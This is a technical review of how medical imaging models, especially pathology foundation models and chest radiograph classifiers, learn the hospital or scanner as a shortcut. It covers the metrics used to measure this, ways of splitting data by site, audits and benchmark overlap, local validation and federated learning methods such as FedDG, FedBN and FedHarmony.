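Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. DenseNet had been trained on everyday photographs and KimiaNet on classifying cancers from the archive's own slides, but neither had been trained to recognise sites. The team trained a probe with two hidden layers on each network's features. The probe identified the correct institution, out of the 24 that had each supplied more than 1% of the slides,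 for 70% of slides with DenseNet's features and 86% with KimiaNet's.

KimiaNet's features might reveal the institution only because they encode the cancer type, since institutions supplied different cancers. The team therefore tested how well each network's features predicted the institution within each of 30 cancer types. KimiaNet's features still predicted it better in every type, by 14% on average. The team concludes that KimiaNet had used the institution as a shortcut to the cancer type. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because a network trained on tissue may encode more of everything visible in tissue, including the stain, whether or not its final layer uses that information.

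Features that reveal the site do more direct harm in image search, which finds the slides whose features are most similar to those of a given slide. Search has no final layer that could learn to ignore the hospital. Ten of the archive's 40 prostate slides in this test came from the University of Pittsburgh. A search for the five slides most similar to each of those ten returned 50 results, and 43 of them were also from Pittsburgh. If the hospital had made no difference, about 12 would have been from there.

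Classification errors can also depend on the hospital. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches from the same archive, covering five cancers and five tissue suppliers. A linear probe predicted the supplier with at least 93% accuracy for every model, and 99.3% for Phikon-v2. They took ten patches from each slide and don't mention keeping a slide's patches together when splitting the data, so the probe may have recognised some slides.

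Their analysis of errors does not have this weakness. They classified each patch by the most common cancer among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer. These neighbours cannot come from the patch's own slide, because all patches from a slide have the same cancer label. All five suppliers had provided breast and colon cancer, so if the supplier made no difference, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same supplier as the misclassified patch for those cancers. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

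Logistic regression also made errors more often on the patches that nearest-neighbour classification often got wrong because of the supplier, even though a trained final layer might be expected to avoid this by giving little weight to the features that reveal the supplier.

In June 2026, Kömen and colleagues published PathoROB, a test of 20 foundation models, in *Nature Communications*. They balanced tissue types across centres, so the diagnosis should reveal little about the centre. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the models' features still identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

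### Two robustness indices with one name

Probe accuracy is this high for every model, so it does little to show which one is safest. The *robustness index* instead measures whether patches have similar features because they show the same kind of tissue or because they come from the same centre. Two versions are in use, and their values are not comparable.

De Jong and colleagues count the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and calculate

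ratio = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same centre)

PathoROB's version ignores neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give it as

index = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre, both added up over all patches. The ratio has no upper limit, whereas the index runs from 0 to 1. The table applies both to two invented patches with ten neighbours each.

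| Neighbours | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same centre | 4 | 7 |
| Same class, other centre (SO) | 3 | 2 |
| Other class, same centre (OS) | 2 | 1 |
| Other class, other centre | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio (2025) | 7/6 = 1.17 | 9/8 = 1.13 |
| Index (PathoROB) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Patch 1 has the higher ratio and patch 2 the higher index, so no formula can convert one measure into the other. When calculated on the same neighbours, the two measures match only in which influence they show to be stronger. When SO equals OS, the ratio is 1 and the index is 0.5.

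Mixing the scales can make a poor model look good. Phikon-v2 has a ratio of 0.74, which means that the centre dominates. An index of 0.74 means that SO neighbours outnumber OS neighbours by nearly three to one. Grisi and colleagues found that index for another model, H0-mini, on PathoROB's lymph-node slides, where Phikon-v2's index was 0.02. Ebbert and Della Corte quote both measures in one article, with the ratios in a table and PathoROB's index range of 0.463 to 0.877 in the text. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the ratio with 25 neighbours instead of 50, which can also change the values.

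A weakness of PathoROB's index is that it ignores neighbours that share both a patch's class and its centre, as most of the nearest ones do. On the lymph-node slides, the index used 11 neighbours per patch, but the first one that counted was typically at about rank 149. Only 10% to 46% of the patches contributed to the score, depending on the model, so each model was scored on a different selection of patches.

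Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a margin called CRoMa. For each patch, they find the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and average the distances to each group:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If neighbours of the same class from other centres are 0.2 away on average, and neighbours of another class from the same centre are 0.3 away, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that the neighbours from the same centre are closer, even though their class is different. On the lymph-node slides, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and was positive for 13 of the 20 models.

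Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, but the margin was zero or below for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 23% with CONCH. Every model had some patches like this.

### Does a more readable site mean a worse model?

The centre could be read accurately from the features of even the most robust models. A nearest-neighbour probe identified it with a balanced accuracy of 0.957 for Virchow2 and at least 0.91 for all 20 models. Still, models with more readable centres nearly always had lower margins (a rank correlation of −0.94). Part of this correlation is expected, because the probe and the margin both depend on which patches lie nearest. A linear probe might rank the models differently.

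Grisi and colleagues also tested whether the margin predicts harm. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen features, varying the link between tissue class and centre in the training data from absent to complete, and measured how much performance each classifier lost. Models with higher margins lost less, with rank correlations across three collections of 0.88 to 0.93 on centres that had supplied training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on other centres. PathoROB's index ranked the models about as well on familiar centres. The margin's main advantage is that it identifies the individual patches at risk. The index's success at ranking also gives some reason to welcome the gains in the index that *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports from fine-tuning on matched scans.

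The prostate slides provide a counterexample. HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, made the slide easiest to identify, at 90.3%. It was also the most accurate at grading cancer on a slide left out of training, at 59.7%. Virchow2 was among the models that made the slide hardest to identify, at 81.0%, but its grading accuracy was only 47.2%. This is weak evidence about sites, because all nine slides came from one hospital. Each slide also came from a different patient, so some of what identified it was the patient's own tissue. Still, a model that records more detail may well be better at recognising both the disease and the slide.

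### Less readable, but no better

In April 2026, Bouaziz and Chebouba reported what happened to a pneumonia classifier when an adversary made the site harder to read. They pretrained a network on radiographs from NIH and from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, without using any diagnoses. They froze the network and trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH images. They used 7,000 images from each collection for the probe.

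| Average of three runs | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Site probe accuracy (guessing: 0.50) | 0.989 | 0.850 |
| Pneumonia AUC, RSNA images | 0.780 | 0.724 |
| Pneumonia AUC, CheXpert images | 0.731 | 0.800 |

The adversary removed some site information, but much remained. The difference in pneumonia rates can't account for the 0.850. Pneumonia appeared in 0.9% of NIH's training images and 2.4% of CheXpert's, so guessing the collection from pneumonia alone would be right only 50.8% of the time, even with perfect detection. Other differences between the patients might contribute more.

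The change in AUC is much less certain. The fall on the RSNA images is within the variation between runs with the adversary, and the CheXpert test set had only eight images with pneumonia. Bouaziz and Chebouba reasonably conclude that the adversary reduced leakage without reliably improving diagnosis.

The researchers wrongly describe the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) images as coming from a "held-out hospital". RSNA issued them for a pneumonia-detection contest in 2018. *Weakly Labeled Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* describes them as 26,684 radiographs selected from the NIH collection, and *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* also traces them to NIH. Both the pretraining and the pneumonia classifier had used NIH images. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, which they don't mention doing, the network may have trained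 on some of the test images.

The 0.780 and 0.724 are therefore closer to internal test scores, though with different labels because the contest's organisers had the images labelled again. They do not measure performance at a new hospital. The new labels might also explain why the network trained with the adversary scored 0.72 on the RSNA images but only 0.59 on NIH validation images, although that validation set had just 27 cases of pneumonia.

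The test was also unlikely to show a benefit from the adversary. The adversary was meant to remove whatever distinguishes NIH images from CheXpert images, but every RSNA image comes from NIH. A site signal that raises the score of all NIH images equally doesn't change their ranking, so removing it leaves the AUC the same. The study shows that an adversary can fail to remove site information, but not whether removing it would help on other data.

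Bouaziz and Chebouba list 9,555 RSNA images with pneumonia and 20,672 without. *Bias Analysis* gives the same number without pneumonia but only 6,012 with it. The higher figure may count marked areas of pneumonia, and an image can have several. If so, some patients counted more than once in the AUC.

### Testing whether the classifier uses the site

A probe measures what information a classifier could use. To find out what it does use, researchers can test it on matched test sets, like those that exposed the hip-fracture classifier. Brown and colleagues developed another approach, *shortcut testing*, in which researchers make an attribute more or less readable and check whether the harm changes with it.

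They added a second head that predicts the patient's age. Passing its gradient back to the feature extractor unchanged makes age easier to read from the features, and reversing the gradient makes it harder. They trained 125 networks, using 25 gradient strengths with five random starting points each. For each network they measured how accurately a linear probe predicted age from the frozen features, and how much the sensitivity and specificity of the diagnosis varied with age. A correlation between the probe's accuracy and this variation indicates a shortcut. They repeated the procedure with race, measuring the variation between racial groups.

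| Diagnosis and attribute | Rank correlation between readability and unequal performance |
|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age, original data | 0.22 |
| The same, age and disease strongly linked | 0.67 |
| The same, ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | 0.18 (not significant) |

The acne classifier shows that features can reveal an attribute well without the classifier relying on it much. Its features revealed age well, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and it missed more acne in older patients. Making age less readable did not reliably reduce this inequality (p = 0.07), even though these facts suggest a shortcut. The inequality may have another cause, such as acne looking different in older people, but a weak shortcut remains possible.

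Shortcut testing works only if the training varies the attribute's readability over a wide range. It can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure its size. If strong reversal damages the features in general, diagnosis may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the attribute, so Brown and colleagues excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8.

Brown and colleagues tested age and race, but their procedure could also test hospitals. The extra head would predict the site, and the measure of harm would be either the difference in sensitivity and specificity between hospitals or the loss of AUC at a hospital that supplied no training data. Bouaziz and Chebouba's experiment resembles two points on such a curve, one with the adversary and one without. A full test would need many adversary strengths, more than three runs at each, and images from a hospital that is actually new.

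## How should hospitals be divided between training and testing?

A test measures performance at a new hospital only if the researchers excluded that hospital's data from training. Researchers usually divide data at random, which puts images from every large hospital in both the training and test sets. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise researchers to decide whether the model will be used on new images, patients, machines or hospitals, and to hold out that unit for testing.

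| What researchers hold out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random images | The model works on more images of patients it has already seen |
| Patients | It works on new patients at the training hospitals, while machines and disease rates stay the same |
| Groups of sites (preserved-site folds) | It works on average at unfamiliar hospitals like those in the collection |
| One site at a time (leave-one-site-out) | The same, with a separate score for each hospital |
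| A separate collection (external test) | It works at those hospitals, even with different labelling and file processing |

Splitting images at random can inflate scores. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy was up to 41 percentage points too high because tissue from the same patient was in both the training and test data. Keeping all of a patient's images in one set or the other avoids this, but it can still reward a network for recognising hospitals, as the pooled test of the pneumonia detector did.

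Repeating a split many times doesn't correct for holding out the wrong unit. If every hospital appears in both the training and test sets each time, the scores may agree closely and still measure performance only at hospitals already seen in training.

The test hospital should also play no part in choosing settings such as λ. In a leave-one-site-out test with five hospitals, a developer can set one aside for testing, compare settings by leaving out each of the other four in turn, and then train on all four with the best setting. Repeating this for each of the five hospitals, with ten settings to try, takes 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 training runs.

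### Keeping each site in one fold

Howard and colleagues measured how much the choice of split matters for tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Their network identified the submitting site almost perfectly, and its average AUC stayed above 0.85 with every stain normalisation method they tried.

A very small difference in staining may be enough for a network to tell slides apart. One simulation used 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of them by no more than 5%. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00. Converting the slides to greyscale lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

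The team then trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours across six cancers. They divided the slides into three groups, or folds, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until they had tested on each fold. In the standard version, they balanced the folds by outcome and ignored the site. In *preserved-site cross-validation*, they put all the slides from a site into one fold, so no site was in both the training and test data.

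Keeping sites whole makes it harder to give each fold a similar share of each outcome. Howard and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Let m_sc be 1 if site *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise, and let n_sf be the number of patients at site *s* with outcome *f*. For *k* folds, a program minimises

error = Σ over c and f of (Σ_s m_sc n_sf − Σ_s n_sf / k)²

while placing each site in exactly one fold. The first sum in the brackets is the number of patients with that outcome in the fold, and the second is the number that a perfectly balanced fold would have.

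For example, suppose six hospitals supply slides from patients with and without a mutation.

| Hospital | With mutation | Without mutation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 70 |
| C | 25 | 45 |
| D | 15 | 55 |
| E | 35 | 45 |
| F | 5 | 55 |

There are 120 patients with the mutation and 300 without, so each of three folds should have 40 with it and 100 without. Pairing hospitals A with E, B with F and C with D gives three folds of 140 patients, but they contain 65, 15 and 40 patients with the mutation. The error, which is the sum of squared differences from the targets, is 25² + 25² for patients with the mutation and the same for those without, or 2,500 in total. Pairing A with B, C with D and E with F reduces the error to zero. A computer could try all 729 ways of assigning six hospitals to three folds, but 40 hospitals would allow about 10¹⁹, so the team used a commercial optimisation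 program.

The method balances the folds but not the hospitals within them. In the last fold, 44% of E's patients and 8% of F's have the mutation. A network trained on this fold can still learn to associate E's stain with the mutation, but it can't use that association to recognise E in the test.

Howard and colleagues perfectly balanced 32 of the 58 features. For seven features, all in bowel cancer, at least one group was more than ten patients off balance. One organisation had supplied most of the bowel cancer patients with a known result for microsatellite instability, a marker of faulty DNA repair, so a single fold contained over three quarters of those patients.

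### What fell and what held

The AUC fell by an average of 0.069 when sites were kept whole. Individual results ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in the standard test, 51 had lower scores in the preserved-site test, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of them significantly better than chance.

| Prediction | Standard folds | Preserved-site folds |
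|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry, bowel cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Performance fell much less for features that pathologists can see in the tissue. It showed no difference for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or HER2 status in breast cancer, and fell very little for oestrogen and progesterone receptor status, the main types of breast cancer and the grade of kidney tumours. It also fell little, if at all, for some mutations, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in bowel cancer.

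A lower score does not by itself establish a shortcut. Some of the genetic changes were rare, so chance may explain part of the fall in their scores. But if the networks generally did worse at new hospitals, their scores for tumour grade should have fallen as well as those for ancestry. The pattern is easier to explain if the networks relied on the hospital's identity when the tissue gave little information about what they were predicting.

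Howard and colleagues also tested directly for the shortcut at the University of Chicago, the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks wrongly attributed African ancestry to tissue from Chicago significantly more often when Chicago's slides had also been in the training data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry, and the significance test treated 2,206 small image tiles as separate cases. For a claim about new patients, Baygin and colleagues would count patients rather than tiles.

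Stain normalisation helped somewhat, lowering the share of predictable features that fell to chance in the preserved-site test from 35.7% to between 17.5% and 26.8%. The team recommends using it, but not as a substitute for separating the sites.

### Checks that need no new hospital

A site-only baseline, which predicts the diagnosis from the hospital alone, takes minutes to run. For ADHD, it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the MRI classifier. That difference amounts to two or three of the 171 people in the test, though *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* describes the MRI result as much higher.

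A high baseline is a reason to investigate, so the same researchers drew new test sets with equal numbers of patients and healthy people from each site. The site alone could then predict the diagnosis with only 50% accuracy. The MRI classifier still scored 69.9% for ADHD and 63.5% for autism. It scored 68% at the Oregon site, which had 28 healthy people to six patients before balancing, so it was not simply calling everyone there healthy. The classifier had evidently learned more than the sites' disease rates. However, all these sites had also supplied training data, and the brain-activity features predicted the site with 92% accuracy. When the researchers removed the components that varied most between sites, the model could no longer diagnose well.

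Another check deliberately links one hospital to one diagnosis. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, trained networks to distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, using TCGA slides. They first trained without any samples from a supplier called Asterand and tested on Asterand samples. Then they added only Asterand's squamous cases to the training data and tested on the same samples again.

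| Training data | Errors on adenocarcinoma (of 256) | Errors on squamous cancer (of 257) |
|---|---|---|
| Two other centres | 48 | 149 |
| The same, plus Asterand's squamous cases | 198 | 2 |

More data from Asterand made the network far worse at recognising adenocarcinoma there. It had apparently learned to associate Asterand's slides with squamous cancer. The paper's measure, the *Deceptive Signal*, subtracts the change in the error rate for the added class from the change for the missing class, which gives 0.58 − (−0.573) = 1.153 on a scale from −2 to 2.

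The rise in errors for the missing class is more informative than the combined figure. But errors on squamous cancer should fall once the network is trained on squamous slides from Asterand, even if it learns only real signs of disease. The added cases also make squamous cancer more common in training, which could lead the network to predict it more often at every hospital. Also testing the network on the other two centres would show how much of the rise is specific to Asterand. Because the experimenter creates the link between hospital and class, the test measures how readily a network learns the shortcut, not whether a classifier trained on both classes from every centre has learned it.

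The average signal over five runs was positive for each of three network designs and every choice of centre. But the highest figure, 1.15 for one design, doesn't match the error rates printed beside it, which give 0.37. The tables also seem to swap the names of the two cancers compared with the worked example.

Before training a diagnostic model, developers can also check which metadata it might use as a shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), a project of Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, introduced a method for this called G-AUDIT. It gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* measures how much information the attribute provides about the diagnosis, adjusted for the number of categories. *Detectability* measures how much information a network's guess at the attribute, made from the image alone, provides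 about its true value. Where disease causes the image's appearance, G-AUDIT uses a separate network for each diagnosis, trained only on images with that diagnosis, for the same reason that a site probe should work within one diagnosis.

They tested it on a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, leaving out images with missing records. The year of collection and the image's original height and width had the highest combined scores. The year had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.86, while the patient's age had 0.035 and 0.11. Year and image size probably reflect which camera or clinic the image came from. The team had resized every image before the test, so traces of the original size must have remained in the pixels.

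To see how much such a cue could hurt performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with about the same utility to the training images, then reversed its link to cancer in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is close to a worst case because the mark was always visible and its link to cancer reversed completely. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible planted artefacts in experiments with hundreds of trained models.

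An expert has to judge whether each attribute is a shortcut or a useful sign of disease, because both may have high utility and detectability. The audit also covers only recorded attributes. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, describes a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler and are taken with a different camera from the one used at a general clinic. If the metadata name the clinic, the audit could flag it, but someone would still have to look at the pictures to notice the rulers.

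### Benchmarks whose sites overlap

When many teams use the same test set, a fault in its split affects all their results. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined public benchmarks for models that answer written questions about tissue slides. Most of these benchmarks use slides from TCGA, so the researchers could compare patient and site codes between eight training collections and four test sets.

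The WSI-VQA benchmark correctly puts no patient in both its training and test halves, but every source site in the test half also appears in the training half. In WSI-Bench, 83.1% of test patients also appear in the training half. One training collection shares no patients with any of the four test sets, but it includes 10% to 11% of the sites in three of them. The real overlap between hospitals may be larger, because one hospital can have several TCGA site codes.

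The models receive features from a frozen foundation model, and those features contain information about the site. A linear probe identified the site from them with an AUC of 0.955 for one foundation model and 0.980 for another.

How much the overlap inflates published scores is less certain. For one model, accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points higher on patients from its training data than on others. The largest gap depends on only 14 questions about unfamiliar patients. The model answered nine of them correctly, and one more correct answer would have nearly closed the gap. The four groups that the researchers compared also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison concerns familiar patients and doesn't isolate the effect of a familiar site. Howard's two kinds of fold are better evidence for that effect.

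Zhang and colleagues want every claim about unfamiliar data to include the percentages of test patients and test sites that were in the training data, and separate scores for the test data that overlaps with the training data and the test data that doesn't. They also recommend new test sets from hospitals that are not in any major public training collection, with a portion that the organisers never release.

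### What a held-out hospital can't settle

Keeping each site's patients together can remove real biology along with the shortcut. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a link between tissue and outcome occurs at only one site. Ancestry in breast cancer comes close to that case, because when Chicago is in the test fold, the network can't train on the only site where most patients had African ancestry. The AUC of 0.507 therefore doesn't prove that ancestry has no visible connection to the tissue, and earlier research has found higher tumour grades among African American patients.

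It is also useful to split the data by patient, so that the network can learn from every hospital, and calculate the AUC separately within each one. This needs enough patients with each outcome at each hospital, and the result supports claims only about hospitals the network was trained on. Howard and colleagues suggest studying demographic features in slides stained and scanned at a single centre.

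Testing on only a few hospitals also gives an imprecise average score. Suppose a classifier's AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the hospitals' scores are independent, the 95% interval around the average is about ±0.13 with four hospitals and ±0.04 with 16. More images from the same four hospitals would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* cites an autism study in which researchers left out each of 16 sites in turn and reported an accuracy of 66.8% ± 5.4 points.

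Even a precise average across hospitals is a poor guide to performance at a particular hospital. In the invented example with 16 hospitals, the AUC at the next hospital could easily be 0.18 above or below the average. An external test has the same limit, since it measures performance only at the hospitals it includes. A classifier may do well at three university hospitals and badly at a small clinic with an old machine.

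*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* proposes estimating a model's external performance from the training data by measuring how much bias the dataset contains and how much the model relies on that bias. The study covered 207,487 patients in 13 datasets, including radiographs, CT scans and heart recordings. On average, ordinary evaluation overestimated accuracy on external data by 20%, while the new estimates were within 4% of the measured values. Such an estimate could help a developer decide whether a model is worth testing externally, but it can't account for faults in machines not yet in use.

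### Testing again at each hospital

A hospital that plans to use a classifier can test it on its own patients by running it on a series of recent images, without acting on the results, and comparing its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Staff should check the sensitivity and false alarms for each scanner at the threshold they intend to use. Howard and colleagues advise further testing at individual institutions when outcomes differ greatly between sites, even if the model has passed an external test.

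Local tests need many images when the disease is rare. If 1% of images show disease, a hospital needs about 5,000 images to find 50 patients who have it. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Lab Manager quotes Haoran Zhang, an MIT researcher who co-wrote a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, who advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough.

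One local test isn't sufficient, because hospitals change. The breast-screening AI whose recalls quadrupled after a software upgrade could have passed a test the week before. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also pass if the shortcut still works at that hospital, but the link between scanner and disease may disappear if the hospital later moves its wards to a new machine. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test after a new machine, an upgrade or a change in referrals. Between tests, staff can track the share of patients the classifier flags on each scanner, which requires no diagnoses. A sudden change in that share is a reason to investigate, although it doesn't identify the cause.

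Reporting guidelines cover some of the information that readers need to judge a split. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should report the number and location of the centres, and differences in performance between hospitals if they examined them. They are not required to hold hospitals out. Baygin and colleagues add that "10-fold cross-validation" is an insufficient description, because readers also need to know which unit the researchers kept together and which data they used for every choice. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found no established checklist for assessing the quality of public image collections as training material, and adapted a set of published quality criteria, TRIPOD+AI, and a related tool for judging the risk of bias.

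In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for independent training and test sets, and list patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence between them. They also call for monitoring models after they go into use.

FDA clearance does not replace a local test. Under the 510(k) route, a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. An analysis from August 2026 linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials, and only 3 of 1,059 in radiology, according to 2 Minute Medicine. AuntMinnie reports a proposal for prospective studies of at least 500 patients before clearance and trials of more than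 2,000 patients at several centres afterwards. Such trials would give a better estimate of how much performance varies between hospitals, but each new hospital would still have to test the device on its own scanners and patients.

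## Can hospitals train a transferable model without pooling images?

Most training methods described so far need images from several hospitals in one place, which privacy law or hospital policy may forbid. *Federated learning* leaves the images where they are. Each participant, called a *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends back only the result.

The standard procedure, *federated averaging*, repeats four steps:

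1. A central server sends the same network to every client.
2. Each client trains it for a few passes through its own images.
3. Each client returns its weights, the numbers inside the network that training has changed.
4. The server averages the weights, and the next round starts from that average.

If client *k* has N_k of the N images and returns the weights θ_k, the shared weights are

θ = Σ (N_k / N) θ_k

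For example, if a hospital with 3,000 images returns 0.8 for one weight and a hospital with 1,000 images returns 0.4, the shared value is 0.7.

The procedure was designed to serve the hospitals that take part. In *FedDG*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) aimed for a shared model that also works at hospitals that took no part in training. They call this harder goal *federated domain generalisation*.

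Researchers usually treat each client as one environment, as Song, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *TreeFedDG*. This requires no metadata, since where an image is stored already identifies its hospital. But it makes comparing sites hard, because an adversary has to learn how one scanner's images differ from another's and no participant holds images from both.

### How one hospital's signature reaches the shared model

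It might seem that a network can't link a hospital to a disease if nobody ever puts two hospitals' images side by side. The invented cancer and community hospitals show that it can. Suppose a very simple model calculates

log-odds of a tumour = b + w·s

where *s* is 1 if the image carries the signature of the cancer hospital's scanner and 0 otherwise. Training starts with w = 0 and with *b* set so that every image gets a probability of 25%, the overall tumour rate.

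At the cancer hospital, 40% of images show a tumour, so the predicted probability is 0.15 too low. Every image there carries the signature, so local training can't separate an error in *b* from an error in *w*, and it raises both. At the community hospital, the predicted probability is 0.15 too high, but no image carries the signature, so training lowers only *b*.

| | Push on *b* | Push on *w* |
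|---|---|---|
| Cancer hospital | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Community hospital | −0.15 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | +0.075 |

After enough rounds, the model predicts 40% for every image from the cancer hospital and 10% for every other image. Pooled training would have produced the same shortcut. If each client takes one training step per round, using all its images, federated averaging is the same calculation as training on the pool. A hospital where almost every image shows disease raises *w* even more.

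The hospitals could remove this push by sharing their counts of diseased and healthy images. Each could then weight its own images so that its disease rate matches the overall rate, as in ordinary rebalancing. The same counts are enough to calculate the AUC a model would get by recognising the site alone. Reweighting doesn't work for a hospital whose images are all diseased or all healthy, because it has no images of the other class to weight.

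Testing is easier in one respect. Each hospital calculates the AUC on its own patients, so recognising the hospital can't raise the score.

### Exchanging the style of images

FedDG gives each hospital some of the other hospitals' image style. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The *amplitude spectrum* records how strong each wave is, and the *phase spectrum* records where its peaks lie. Overall brightness and shading depend largely on the amplitudes of the broad waves, while the phases mostly determine where edges and organs appear. Each hospital puts the amplitude spectra of all its training images into a shared bank that every hospital can use, and keeps the phase spectra to itself.

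To restyle an image, a client picks another hospital's spectrum from the bank and mixes the broad waves:

new amplitude = (1 − λ) × own amplitude + λ × other hospital's amplitude

The client draws λ at random between 0 and 1. If a wave has strength 10 in the client's image and 20 in the other, λ = 0.3 gives 13. The client does not change the fine waves, and it adds back its own phases to obtain the same anatomy in a different style. The network then takes a trial training step on the original image, and the client adjusts the weights so that such a step also helps on the restyled copies. An extra penalty targets the edges of organs, where outlines tend to be wrong at new hospitals.

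Restyling can break the link between style and disease. Suppose the two invented hospitals each add one fully restyled copy of every image. Each style then appears on 1,000 images from the cancer hospital, 400 with tumours, and 1,000 from the community hospital, 100 with tumours, so the tumour rate is 25% for both styles. Unlike weighting, this works even if one hospital has only diseased patients. But it works only for the part of the signature that the hospitals exchange. Fine noise and text markers are not exchanged, so they still identify the original hospital. And if a disease changes the broad shading, as fluid in the chest does, restyling may obscure signs of the disease.

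Liu and colleagues tested FedDG on outlining structures in retinal photographs from four datasets and the prostate in MRI scans from six datasets, and reported better results than earlier methods on both tasks. Outlining is a weak test for shortcuts, because knowing which hospital a scan came from does little to help a model find the edge of the prostate.

### Keeping normalisation local

Many networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. In a method called FedBN, each hospital keeps its own version of these layers and shares the rest of the network. If a hospital's scanner raises a feature's value in every image, that hospital's layers subtract the shift.

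In *FL-MedSegBench*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared FedBN and 12 other methods on nine outlining tasks built from 27 datasets. On breast cancer tissue from three scanners, the average Dice score rose from 0.668 with plain averaging to 0.744 with FedBN, though the test had only about 12 images per scanner. On images of bowel polyps, it rose from 0.744 to 0.783. FedBN did slightly worse than plain averaging on prostate MRI and breast ultrasound, so the paper's statement that methods like FedBN consistently do better is too strong.

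A hospital that took no part in training has no normalisation layers of its own. It could estimate the means and standard deviations from its unlabelled images, but a different disease rate would distort them, as it does with ComBat. The benchmark did not test FedBN on unseen data.

### Adversaries with nothing to compare

A site head trained at only one hospital can predict that hospital for every image, regardless of the features. Once it does, it gives the feature extractor no useful signal for removing site information.

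In *FedHarmony*, Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2022) adapted their earlier unlearning method, which uses a confusion loss, to get round this. Each hospital shares the mean and standard deviation of every feature. Another hospital can then draw random features from normal distributions with those values and train its site head to distinguish them from its own real features. The server averages the hospitals' model weights, counting each hospital equally, and a *proximal term* penalises local weights for moving far from the shared ones.

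They predicted age from brain scans at four sites in the ABIDE collection, with between 35 and 127 people per site for training.

| Training | Average error (years) | Site named correctly (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled images | 3.70 | 86% |
| Federated averaging | 3.69 | 64% |
| Averaging with proximal term | 3.61 | 62% |
| FedHarmony | 3.42 | 29% |

The gain of 0.27 years over plain averaging was measured on 84 test subjects. Unlearning failed badly without the proximal term and the equal weights. The error was 8.23 years, and the site was identified correctly 95% of the time.

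All four sites took part, so the experiment doesn't test the model on an unfamiliar hospital. In the closest case, Trinity, the smallest site, shared its feature statistics but no ages. The error there was 4.69 years, compared with 5.96 for the proximal method alone, though the test included only ten people.

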